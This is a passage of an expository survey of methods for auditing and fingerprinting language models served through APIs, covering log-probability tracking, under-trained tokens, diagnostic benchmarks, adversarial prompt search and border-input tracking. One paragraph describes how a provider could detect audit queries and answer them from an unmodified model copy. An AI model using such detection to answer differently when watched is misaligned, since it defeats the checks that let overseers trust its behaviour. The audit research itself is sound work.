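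They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with a test that uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. The costs are for collecting one set of responses every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Data from each model | Average ROC AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities of the first token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
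| Multiple-choice test | Whether each of 100 answers is correct | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | The text of responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The methods clearly differ in cost, but the first two intervals overlap too much for the averages to show convincingly which method is more sensitive. The averages also depend on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard variants. Log Probability Tracking has a clearer lead on the hardest variants. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights, it reached an AUC of 0.9 with 1 in 1,024 removed, the smallest fraction they tried. The multiple-choice test needed 1 in 16 removed to reach that AUC, and Model Equality Testing needed half.

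Log Probability Tracking's advantage over its competitors cannot all be credited to its prompt, the letter "x", because the method also has access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues did not test the other combinations, such as log probabilities after a Wikipedia passage or text alone after "x", but their results suggest that access matters more. They tried 16 prompts with log probabilities, and the AUC for the longest, at 33 tokens, was only about 1% higher than for the single letter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, relies on border inputs to detect changes without log probabilities. These are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. The choice of prompt therefore seems to matter much more when the investigator can see only text.

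The 1% result is good evidence that a prompt can be short and unrelated to the change. It is weaker evidence for random tokens, since "x" was chosen arbitrarily, not drawn at random from a vocabulary.

### Changes that a meaningless prompt can miss

The argument that most modifications affect all the weights is weakest for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Chauvin and colleagues added these matrices only to the model's attention layers, and had difficulty detecting the change with every method they tested. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Each LoRA step is therefore a much smaller change, and may also matter less to users.

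Other changes may not affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten responses at busy times by making the end-of-text token more probable later in the response. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare. Providers might also send different kinds of request to different versions of a model. Hourly requests with the prompt "x" would then monitor only the version that handles very short prompts.

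A provider that wants to deceive auditors could try to detect their requests and answer them from an unmodified copy of the model. Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate real queries from nonsense, and they were at least 99% accurate on random words. On shuffled text, accuracy was 99.7% for question answering but 87.4% for the sentence-pair task. A one-letter prompt sent every hour is presumably even easier to recognise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu (2026) proposes an audit designed to avoid recognisable query patterns. Chauvin and colleagues argue, however, that a provider caught cheating would suffer more than one that had merely failed to announce an update.

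A provider can also obstruct the method without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each one-letter request more expensive.

### How tokens end up under-trained

Rare-token prompts rely on a different weakness. A model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers stored in its weights. These embeddings are distinct from the text embeddings used to compare responses. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the training text. If a token rarely appears, its embedding stays close to its starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the model never learns what the token means. Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained.

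A vocabulary can include tokens that the training text lacks, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text. The procedure repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and adds the result to the vocabulary. Any string that is common in that collection can therefore become a token, even if all its occurrences come from one file. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to a single document that repeated a mock-Latin variable name to illustrate how long names in Java can be.

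The merging procedure also leaves some tokens that are rarely used. GPT-2's tokenizer has an entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for the fragment "TheNitrome", which the procedure created while building the full name. Once the longer entry exists, the tokenizer almost always uses it instead, so the fragment rarely appears as a token in the model's input.

### Finding under-trained tokens

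Land and Bartolo search for under-trained tokens in two stages. They first rank the vocabulary using the model's weights, and in most models the length of a token's input embedding is enough to do this. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every training step, so an embedding that training never reinforces ends up near zero.

Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to compute the logits for the next token. In these models, every training step pushes down the logits of all the tokens that were not the right answer, and tokens that are never the right answer all drift in the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector $u$, and compute each token's cosine distance from it,

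$$C_i = 1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. A distance near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones and is probably under-trained.

The second stage tests how the model behaves. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and insert each into three prompts that would lead the model to give a normal token a high probability of coming next. The first shows a device that has echoed the token many times and is about to do so again. The second asks what a word means in a setting where every reply starts by quoting the word. The third repeats the token over and over. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

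The procedure's rankings for OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data, closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and testing only the top 2% of the ranking found 175 of them.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 993 | 10 |
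| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | Shared by the Gemma models | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | Shared by the Gemma models | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The first three rows fit the explanation that tokens end up under-trained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. "SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous of these tokens, was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI built the tokenizer. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed tokens, so the vocabulary alone does not determine the count.

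These counts also matter for random-token prompts. About 0.43% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary is confirmed as under-trained, so the probability that 50 uniform draws include at least one such token is

$$1-(1-0.0043)^{50}\approx 0.19.$$

The same calculation gives 46% for Gemma 2B. Many uniform random-token prompts are therefore also rare-token prompts, and an investigator who wants to separate the two kinds has to exclude under-trained tokens before sampling.

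### What rare tokens reveal

Because under-trained tokens depend on the vocabulary, they can be used to identify which tokenizer a closed model uses. Land and Bartolo asked several commercial models to repeat a list of strings, described as passwords, unchanged and one per line. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that are under-trained in other models with the same tokenizer. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates from the Claude 2 vocabulary, but the Claude 3 models did not, which fits other signs that Anthropic had changed its tokenizer. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models. A leaked early version of the model had already suggested that Mistral derived it from Llama 2 70B.

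This makes rare tokens attractive for tracing a model's origin. Later training usually does little to train tokens that are also missing from the new text. Rakuten 7B is a Mistral model with added Japanese vocabulary and further training, and it still shares some under-trained tokens with Mistral's own models. However, two models may share under-trained tokens only because their developers used the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed that "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in both GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which are independent models that use GPT-2's vocabulary.

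Log probabilities can reveal some tokenizer changes without any rare tokens. In one of the changes Chauvin and colleagues detected, an endpoint run by the provider Chutes returned different tokens after "x" but with the same probabilities. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

Rare tokens are a poor basis for measuring how much two models differ. Models respond to them with anything from invented strings to endless repetition, so two runs of the same model may have little in common, and a null comparison would probably give a high and unstable baseline. Land and Bartolo call the link between their rankings and a model's behaviour noisy. A few tokens that pass their repetition test still cause problems in ordinary prompts.

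Comparisons across vocabularies are harder still, because the same text can contain a rare token for one model and not for another. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token for GPT-J, but a model without that entry receives it as several familiar tokens and can repeat it without difficulty. The difference is real, but it concerns one vocabulary entry and indicates almost nothing about how the models would handle an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. It matters more to developers whose systems process web pages or files written by strangers, since such text may contain under-trained tokens by accident or by design, as Land and Bartolo warn.

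### Rare tokens in machine-written prompts

Rare tokens appeared in later work that did not deliberately use them. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for token sequences that differ from a natural prompt but lead a model to produce similar continuations. The search starts from an arbitrary sequence, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for each token, and keeps the best. The resulting prompts look like gibberish; one begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz".

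Melamed and colleagues counted how often each token in these prompts occurred in the training data of two models for which that data was available. The optimized prompts tended to use rarer tokens than the natural prompts, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, the optimized prompts for the model Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural prompts 0.80.

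Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal. If they are right, rare tokens influence a model's output unusually strongly, which would be a reason to include them in a prompt bank meant to expose differences. But they did not test this explanation, and some of their other results suggest otherwise. When they removed tokens one at a time, a single token usually accounted for most of a prompt's effect, and in models without chat training it was most often a punctuation mark. Most of the other tokens had little influence. A search over the whole vocabulary that ignores frequency will also pick up rare tokens by chance, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. Comparing the optimized prompts with both uniform random draws and natural text would help separate the two explanations.

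## The case for constructed diagnostic tasks

Random prompts can show that two models differ, and natural prompts can show by how much, but diagnostic tasks are better for finding out what the difference is. If two models do equally well on short prompts but only one can recall a detail from far back in a long prompt, they probably differ in how they use earlier text.

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which each attention layer could look back only 256 tokens. One version also had a component for copying a token from anywhere earlier in the prompt. On seven standard tests the two averaged 61.6% and 62.5%, a gap that most investigators would ignore. Godey and Artzi then hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and tested whether each model could retrieve it. The ordinary version succeeded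 14.3% of the time and the version with the copying component 99.4%. Godey and Artzi already knew how the models differed, but an auditor comparing two unknown endpoints would have to infer the cause from the gap, which is harder.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each set testing one contrast in English grammar. The investigator adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence,

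$$\log P(s)=\sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

and counts the model as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Guessing would give 50%. The prompt contains no instructions, so the score doesn't depend on how well the model follows them.

Two models that Warstadt and colleagues tested, both now outdated, show why a breakdown by task is useful. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, scored 69.8% overall and Transformer-XL scored 69.6%. But Transformer-XL was nearly 10 points better on sentences that leave out a repeated noun and 11 points worse on irregular verb forms such as "broken".

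If a model often assigns a higher probability to "The cats annoys Tim" than to "The cats annoy Tim", it does not reliably apply subject-verb agreement in that kind of sentence. But it may have learned the rule and fail for another reason. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake". The words after the verb also affect a sentence's total probability. Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when Warstadt and colleagues scored whole sentences than when they compared probabilities only at the word that determines whether the sentence is grammatical.

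Success on a single set of sentence pairs can also mislead. On questions built with words such as "what", the models usually identified the ungrammatical sentence when it lacked a necessary gap, but not when it had a gap where none belonged. A model that had learned the general rule should have done both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore recommend drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept only from several sets of pairs.

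The result also depends on the scoring rule. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the same pairs but compares the average log probability per token. Suppose the acceptable sentence has 10 tokens and a total log probability of −40, and the unacceptable one has 11 tokens and a total of −42. The acceptable sentence has the higher total, but the unacceptable one has the higher average (about −3.8 per token, against −4.0). An investigator comparing two models with different tokenizers has to choose the rule in advance.

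Both rules need the probability of text that the investigator supplies. Commercial services that return log probabilities only for the most likely next tokens rarely provide it. The investigator can instead ask a chat model which sentence is acceptable, but a wrong answer could then also come from misunderstanding the question.

### Repeated random sequences

In this design, the investigator presents a random sequence of tokens twice. After "lamp seven cloud border mat lamp seven cloud", a model that copies from context should give "border" a high probability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that random tokens rule out the easier method of guessing a word that would plausibly fit.

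A simple score is the average log probability of tokens in the second copy minus the average in the first. If the investigator draws uniformly from 50,000 tokens, no model can be expected to average better than about −10.8 on the first copy, since $\ln(1/50{,}000) \approx -10.8$. A model that copies perfectly would average close to 0 on the second copy, excluding that copy's first token, which is unpredictable because the preceding text doesn't show that a repeat is about to start.

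Olsson and colleagues used such sequences to find induction heads among a model's attention heads, the components that select earlier tokens and pass on information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. They drew 25 tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated them four times. They then scored individual heads rather than the model's success at predicting the repeat.

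*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) used copying as a diagnostic task for models that had overfitted to repeated training data. The models' higher loss on new, ordinary text showed that they had become worse at prediction, and the copying test identified a specific ability that had deteriorated disproportionately.

A low score on the second copy shows that the model isn't using the first copy to predict it, but doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. Godey and Artzi found that standard transformers fail a simple synthetic copying task when the vocabulary is large. They blame the output layer, which produces a probability for every token from a much shorter list of numbers. The attention heads in such a model could be working properly.

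A high score also doesn't identify the mechanism. Godey and Artzi's modified models rely on fewer induction heads than ordinary ones, apparently because the new component performs part of the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effect of switching off the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models. In three of them, this clearly damaged copying more than switching off random heads did, but the evidence was weak in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage, or more.

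The test also covers only one kind of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. When they disabled the single-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model could therefore fail on random sequences and still translate a word or summarize a paragraph, so investigators have to test those abilities separately.

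### Templates with changeable parts

A template is a sentence or problem with slots that software fills from lists of names, numbers or other items. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that builds three types of test from templates and from edits to existing text. The failure rates below come from their 2019 tests of Google's service for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral.

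| Test type | Example | The model fails if | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | It labels the sentence negative | 90.4% |
| Invariance | Replace one place name with another in a tweet to an airline | Its prediction changes | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

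Only the first type needs a correct label for each item. The others need only a rule for how two answers should relate, so they also work on unlabelled text from real users.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, after fine-tuning both to classify sentiment. On a standard test, BERT was 92.7% accurate and RoBERTa 94.8%. On sentences like the one about the plane, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Someone choosing between them for airline reviews would learn more from the difference in failure rates than from the two-point difference in accuracy.

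But BERT also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a score between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. The failures may therefore come more from the missing label and that convention than from any trouble with the word "Australian".

*SetLexSem Challenge* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) tested chat models with templated prompts. In a typical prompt, set A is (32, 77) and set B is (81, 38), and the model must give their union without any explanation. The answer is correct only if it contains exactly those four numbers. Average accuracy across seven models, all since superseded, fell from 90% for sets of two members to 54% for sets of 16.

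Akhbari and colleagues also varied the meanings of the words but kept the task the same. When every word in set A belonged to one category and every word in set B to another, Claude Haiku was right 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when they swapped half the words between the sets, so that each mixed the two categories. With randomly chosen words, it was 81.1%. These differences are good evidence that the words' meanings interfered with a task where they should not matter, though only for this model.

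Other factors are harder to isolate. Long and short words also differ in how common they are, so Akhbari and colleagues compared three-letter and five-letter words within the same frequency band. Claude Haiku did better on the five-letter words in all eight bands they could compare, but the gap ranged from 1.7 to 16.6 points. They do not claim to have separated length from frequency completely. Similarly, a model may fail on one version of a template because another slot changed along with the intended one.

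### Known answers, fresh items and adjustable difficulty

When two models disagree on a diagnostic task, the investigator can tell which is wrong because the investigator knows the correct answer. If one model answers an arithmetic problem with 408 and the other with 418, the investigator can check the arithmetic without a trusted copy of the model or a judge.

Templates also make new items easy to generate. There are more than 16 million ways to fill SetLexSem's two sets with two different two-digit numbers each, so an investigator can draw a new sample for every audit. A model then can't succeed by having memorized the test, although, as Akhbari and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can still train it on the same type of task.

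Generating many items from one template can give a false sense of precision. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is only about 2.5 points either way, but it applies only to accuracy on that template, not to the ability being tested. An investigator who wants to generalize to negation needs templates that express it in many ways, because the evidence is limited more by the number of templates than by the number of names used to fill them.

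Control over difficulty helps because accuracy can't distinguish two models that both score 0% or 100% on a task. GPT-2 already scored 99.6% on one of BLiMP's twelve categories, agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, compared with 97.5% for individual human judges. Counting correct answers would therefore hardly distinguish two better models. The investigator can instead compare the gap in log probability between the two sentences in each pair, or make the task harder, for instance by enlarging the sets. But a harder version may test something else, because a model that fails on sets of 16 may understand unions and have lost track of a long list.

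### Template artefacts

Templates can produce text that nobody would write. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's sentences often have little structural variety and make little sense. Warstadt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that when a sentence is implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", the sentence paired with it is equally implausible, so the grammatical contrast still explains any difference in probability.

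The argument justifies the comparison within a pair. But a model that handles these sentences may not handle the longer and more varied ones people write, so the objection about variety still applies.

A weak baseline can show whether a task's template makes the answer easy to guess. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, on BLiMP. It scored 61.2% overall, so short word sequences alone are not enough to solve the benchmark. But it scored 79.5% on irregular verb forms, slightly above Transformer-XL, so success in that category is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

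### Test items written by a language model

Researchers who find templates too rigid can have a language model write the items. The text is more varied, but it carries the style of the model that wrote it, and the model being tested may score well because that style is familiar. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be.

MathNet-Retrieve is a benchmark for retrieval models, which rank documents by similarity to a query. Each of its 15,000 queries is a mathematics problem, and the model has to find a rewritten version of the same problem among 117,088 documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rewritten versions using a fixed prompt, which the benchmark's creators published.

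Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of a small retrieval model on 6,145 examples each, using the same source problems and settings. For one copy, a computer-algebra system altered formulas and proved that the problem stayed the same. For the other, a model from a different company, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, rewrote the problems using the benchmark's own prompt. They tested both copies on the benchmark and on problems from different countries' olympiad booklets, none of them written by a language model. The table gives the share of queries for which the model ranked a correct document first.

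| Test | Before training | Trained on computer-algebra pairs | Trained on pairs from the benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathNet-Retrieve, easy level | 8.3% | 17.1% | 62.4% |
| Same problem printed in two languages | 84.7% | 56.5% | 66.3% |
| Same problem printed twice in one language | 62.4% | 51.3% | 46.3% |

Training on pairs built like the test raised the score by 54 points, 45 more than training on computer-algebra pairs did. On problems printed in two languages, the model trained on test-like pairs led the one trained on computer-algebra pairs by just under ten points, and both did worse than the untrained model. Within one language, there was no measurable difference between the two trained models.

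Rewrites from a prompt unrelated to the benchmark recovered 30 of the 45 points, and those from a second unrelated prompt recovered 22. Paraphrases made by translating the problems into another language and back recovered fewer than two. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the general style of model-written text. Some training examples were based on the benchmark's queries, but Habibullah and colleagues estimate that this explains only about 1.2 points of the gap.

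The result may not carry over to chat models, which do a different task, and it varied between benchmarks. On MELD, another test of mathematical retrieval, training on imitated items raised the score by 27 points without harming performance on the printed problems, so most of that gain was probably real learning. Still, if a query bank is filled with machine-written questions and one of the two models has trained on more text of that kind, that model's familiarity with the style may be mistaken for a difference in ability.

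Using several generators is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. The style carried over from Gemini to Qwen even though different companies built them. Habibullah and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's correct documents with several prompts, which closed less than two fifths of the gap.

They put more weight on human-written items and recommend keeping part of the benchmark entirely human-written. A model that does much better on the machine-written part is probably benefiting from the style of those items. Human-written items are expensive and may already be in the models' training data, so they work better as a check on a large generated set than as a replacement for it.

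Surface-matched controls address the problem within each item by using the same procedure to write both the right and the wrong answer, so style cannot distinguish them. BLiMP's pairs meet this condition because one template produces both sentences. MathNet-Retrieve's do not, since its correct documents are free rewrites and its wrong ones are small edits of the query. A classifier using only short sequences of characters or words told the two apart with a ROC AUC of 0.750. An investigator can run the same check on a new bank before sending any prompts. Surface-matched controls differ from length-matched neutral prompts, which measure a baseline.

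Building the test pairs with software instead of a language model does not entirely remove the problem. The copy trained on computer-algebra pairs did best on test pairs built the same way. If a gap between two models matters, the investigator should build the task in at least two unrelated ways and check whether the gap appears in both.

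## The case for searching out prompts on which models differ

A diagnostic task can reveal a difference only if somebody thought to test for it. Random samples of natural text avoid that problem, but similar models answer most prompts alike, so most of the sample doesn't show how they differ. The case for searching is that an investigator with limited resources should first find prompts on which the models disagree and then focus on those.

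Suppose two models disagree on 2% of prompts, and the investigator can pay people to judge 500 pairs of answers. A random sample of 500 prompts would contain about 10 disagreements. If software first compared the models' answers to 25,000 prompts, it would find about 500 disagreements, and the judges could spend all their time on those. Searching for disagreements helps most when running the models costs much less than paying the judges, or when the investigator will reuse the prompts many times.

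Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, connect searching for prompts on which models differ to an older tradition of designing experiments in which rival theories predict different results. They point out that nobody needs to know the right answers before searching. If two models contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and people can judge which afterwards.

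### How a search works

Most searches follow the same steps:

1. Generate candidate prompts, for example by drawing them from a collection of text, altering existing prompts or asking a language model to write them.
2. Score each candidate by how much the models' responses differ, or by something that predicts a difference.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Send the kept prompts again and measure the difference on the new responses alone.

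The last step matters because responses vary from run to run, so some candidates score highly by luck. A good score therefore compares the difference between models with the variation within each one. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives two examples of prompts that would score poorly. A request for a romantic poem gets very different answers even from a single model, and a question about who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics gets much the same answer from all of them.

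An investigator can run the search on one reference model or on the pair of models being compared. A search on the pair keeps prompts because the two models differ on them, so a difference on those prompts is expected. A search on one model looks for prompts on which its behaviour is so finely balanced that almost any change to the model would alter it. The investigator can run this search before the second model exists, which suits monitoring. If the model stays the same, its responses to the kept prompts should too, so a difference is still evidence of a change.

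### Controversial sentence pairs

Golan and colleagues searched for pairs of sentences on which language models differ, to find out which of nine models best matched people's sense of how likely a sentence is. The models ranged from a 2-gram model, which is a table of two-word frequencies, to GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One hundred native English speakers saw two eight-word sentences at a time and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. A model was correct if it gave the chosen sentence the higher probability.

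The researchers first paired natural sentences at random. They then used an optimization program to select controversial pairs of natural sentences, in which one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. In one such pair, GPT-2 gave the higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" and ELECTRA gave it to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten participants who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

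Existing text contains only some of the possible disagreements, so Golan and colleagues also built synthetic sentences. They started from a natural sentence $n$ and looked for a sentence $s$ that one model would reject and another would accept:

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\,\log p(s\mid m_{\text{reject}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(s\mid m_{\text{accept}})\ge\log p(n\mid m_{\text{accept}}).$$

The search takes one word at a time and looks through a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most lowers the probability the rejecting model assigns to the sentence. The replacement must not lower the accepting model's probability below its value for the original sentence. The search stops after eight failed attempts in a row. The researchers then swap the two models' roles and start again from the same sentence.

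Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 scores low and ELECTRA scores high. It also produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which ELECTRA scores low and GPT-2 scores high. The two synthetic sentences form a controversial pair because the models rank them in opposite order. Golan and colleagues built 100 such sets for each pair of models and kept 10, choosing the most controversial ones while covering starting sentences from unlikely to likely.

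They also estimated how well a perfect model could do, given that people disagree, by predicting each participant's choices from those of the nine others who saw the same sentences. This estimate is labeled the human benchmark in the table.

| Sentence pairs | How well the models predicted people's choices |
|---|---|
| Random natural pairs | No significant differences between the nine models |
| Selected natural pairs | GPT-2 beat every model except RoBERTa, and six models fell significantly below the human benchmark |
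| Synthetic pairs | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA beat the other six, and every model except GPT-2 fell significantly below the human benchmark |

Even the 2-gram model did quite well on random pairs, but its accuracy fell far below 50% on synthetic pairs. The search clearly made it easier to rank the models. The accuracies mean little outside the experiment, though, because each model's score depends on which other models it was compared with. On a controversial pair, each person's choice agrees with exactly one of the two models, so the average accuracy across all nine models has to be 50%, however good or bad they are.

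The selected natural pairs were also harder for people. At least nine out of ten participants agreed on 52.2% of the random pairs but on 36.6% of the selected ones. Some of the models' disagreements were therefore about sentences with no clear right answer. This was less of a problem for the synthetic pairs, 60.0% of which reached the same level of agreement.

A further test compared each synthetic sentence with the natural sentence it came from. RoBERTa gave "This is why I will never kiss boys" a very slightly higher probability than the original, which had "understand" instead of "kiss". All ten participants preferred the original. When the search used GPT-2 as the accepting model and the 2-gram model as the rejecting one, participants chose the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 cases. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched human judgment, participants would have chosen it at least half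 the time. A search can therefore expose errors in a strong model by pairing it with a very weak one.

All nine models are now obsolete, and the method, like scoring minimal pairs, needs probabilities that commercial services rarely provide.

### Border inputs

A search on one reference model can work with text alone. Chauvin and colleagues presented such a method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

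Border inputs are useful because low temperatures magnify small differences between logits. Suppose a change to a model raises one token's logit by 0.02. If that token was tied with one other for the highest logit, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take tens of thousands of responses to detect reliably. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If the token's logit had already been 1 above the next highest, the model would produce that token practically every time at temperature 0.01, both before and after the change.

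Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Let $h$ be the direction in which the weights change and $J$ the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each weight, so that $v=Jh$ lists how fast each logit moves. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma\,Jh=\frac{1}{T^2}\left[\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\right],$$

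where $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit movements, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero if all the logits move together, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With only two tokens, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)(v_1-v_2)^2}{T^2}.$$

At a tie, $p$ is 1/2 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token leads by a gap $g$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-g/T}$, which is faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. For small changes, the number of responses an ideal test needs is inversely proportional to $\mathrm{SNR}^2$, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 at a tie cuts that number by a factor of 100.

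Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties between logits, though in theory two logits should almost never tie exactly. They attribute the ties to rounding and to run-to-run variation in servers' arithmetic. B3IT therefore relies on the same noise that complicates other comparisons. If a provider made its arithmetic fully repeatable, a search at temperature zero would presumably find nothing, and the investigator would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

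The investigator sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one first token. Chauvin and colleagues chose three draws by calculating the expected number of requests needed to find a border input with two equally likely tokens. If 1% of candidates are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests with two draws, 399 with three and 456 with four, so three is the best choice but barely better than two.

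For monitoring, they sample each of five border inputs 50 times to establish a reference, then three times at each later check. They compare the two sets using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies. If the reference is half "yes" and half "no" and the model now always answers "yes", the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would still score above zero, because three draws can't split evenly. Its distance would average 0.25, so the investigator needs several prompts or repeated checks to tell a changed model from an unchanged one.

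Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on altered copies of nine models, using their TinyChange benchmark. It reached an ROC AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, the next-best method that uses only text output, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87. B3IT performed nearly as well as Log Probability Tracking, so choosing prompts carefully can make up for much of the information lost when a service hides log probabilities.

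Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 single-token prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. They had excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the figures describe cheaper models. Models that reason before answering are harder to test this way. Some return a first token only after the investigator pays for the reasoning, and two endpoints hid the reasoning altogether, which made the method unusable on them.

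In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one endpoint to another. Chauvin and colleagues found that when two endpoints served the same model from different providers, a prompt's odds of being a border input on one were 2.40 times as high if it was a border input on the other (95% interval 2.12 to 2.72). When the endpoints served different models, the odds were 1.07 times as high (1.04 to 1.11).

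Even an odds ratio of 2.40 is a weak association. If 2% of other prompts are border inputs at a second provider, only about 4.7% of the first provider's border inputs would also be border inputs there. An investigator therefore has to run a new search for each endpoint, and probably another after each detected change, since a change tends to break the ties. Border inputs are good for detecting changes at one endpoint but poor as a fixed set of prompts for comparing many models.

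### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Short random prompts look nothing like ordinary use. AdaptPrint, published in August 2026, instead uses natural questions, chosen according to the service's field and its earlier answers. It is meant to identify which of a set of known models a service uses when the provider has added hidden instructions (a system prompt). These instructions can change a model's answers so much that they no longer match answers collected in advance.

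AdaptPrint first has a separate language model write a question suited to the service, such as a question about medicine for a medical assistant. It then compares the service with the candidate models in three ways:

- **Direct probing:** the candidates answer the same question.
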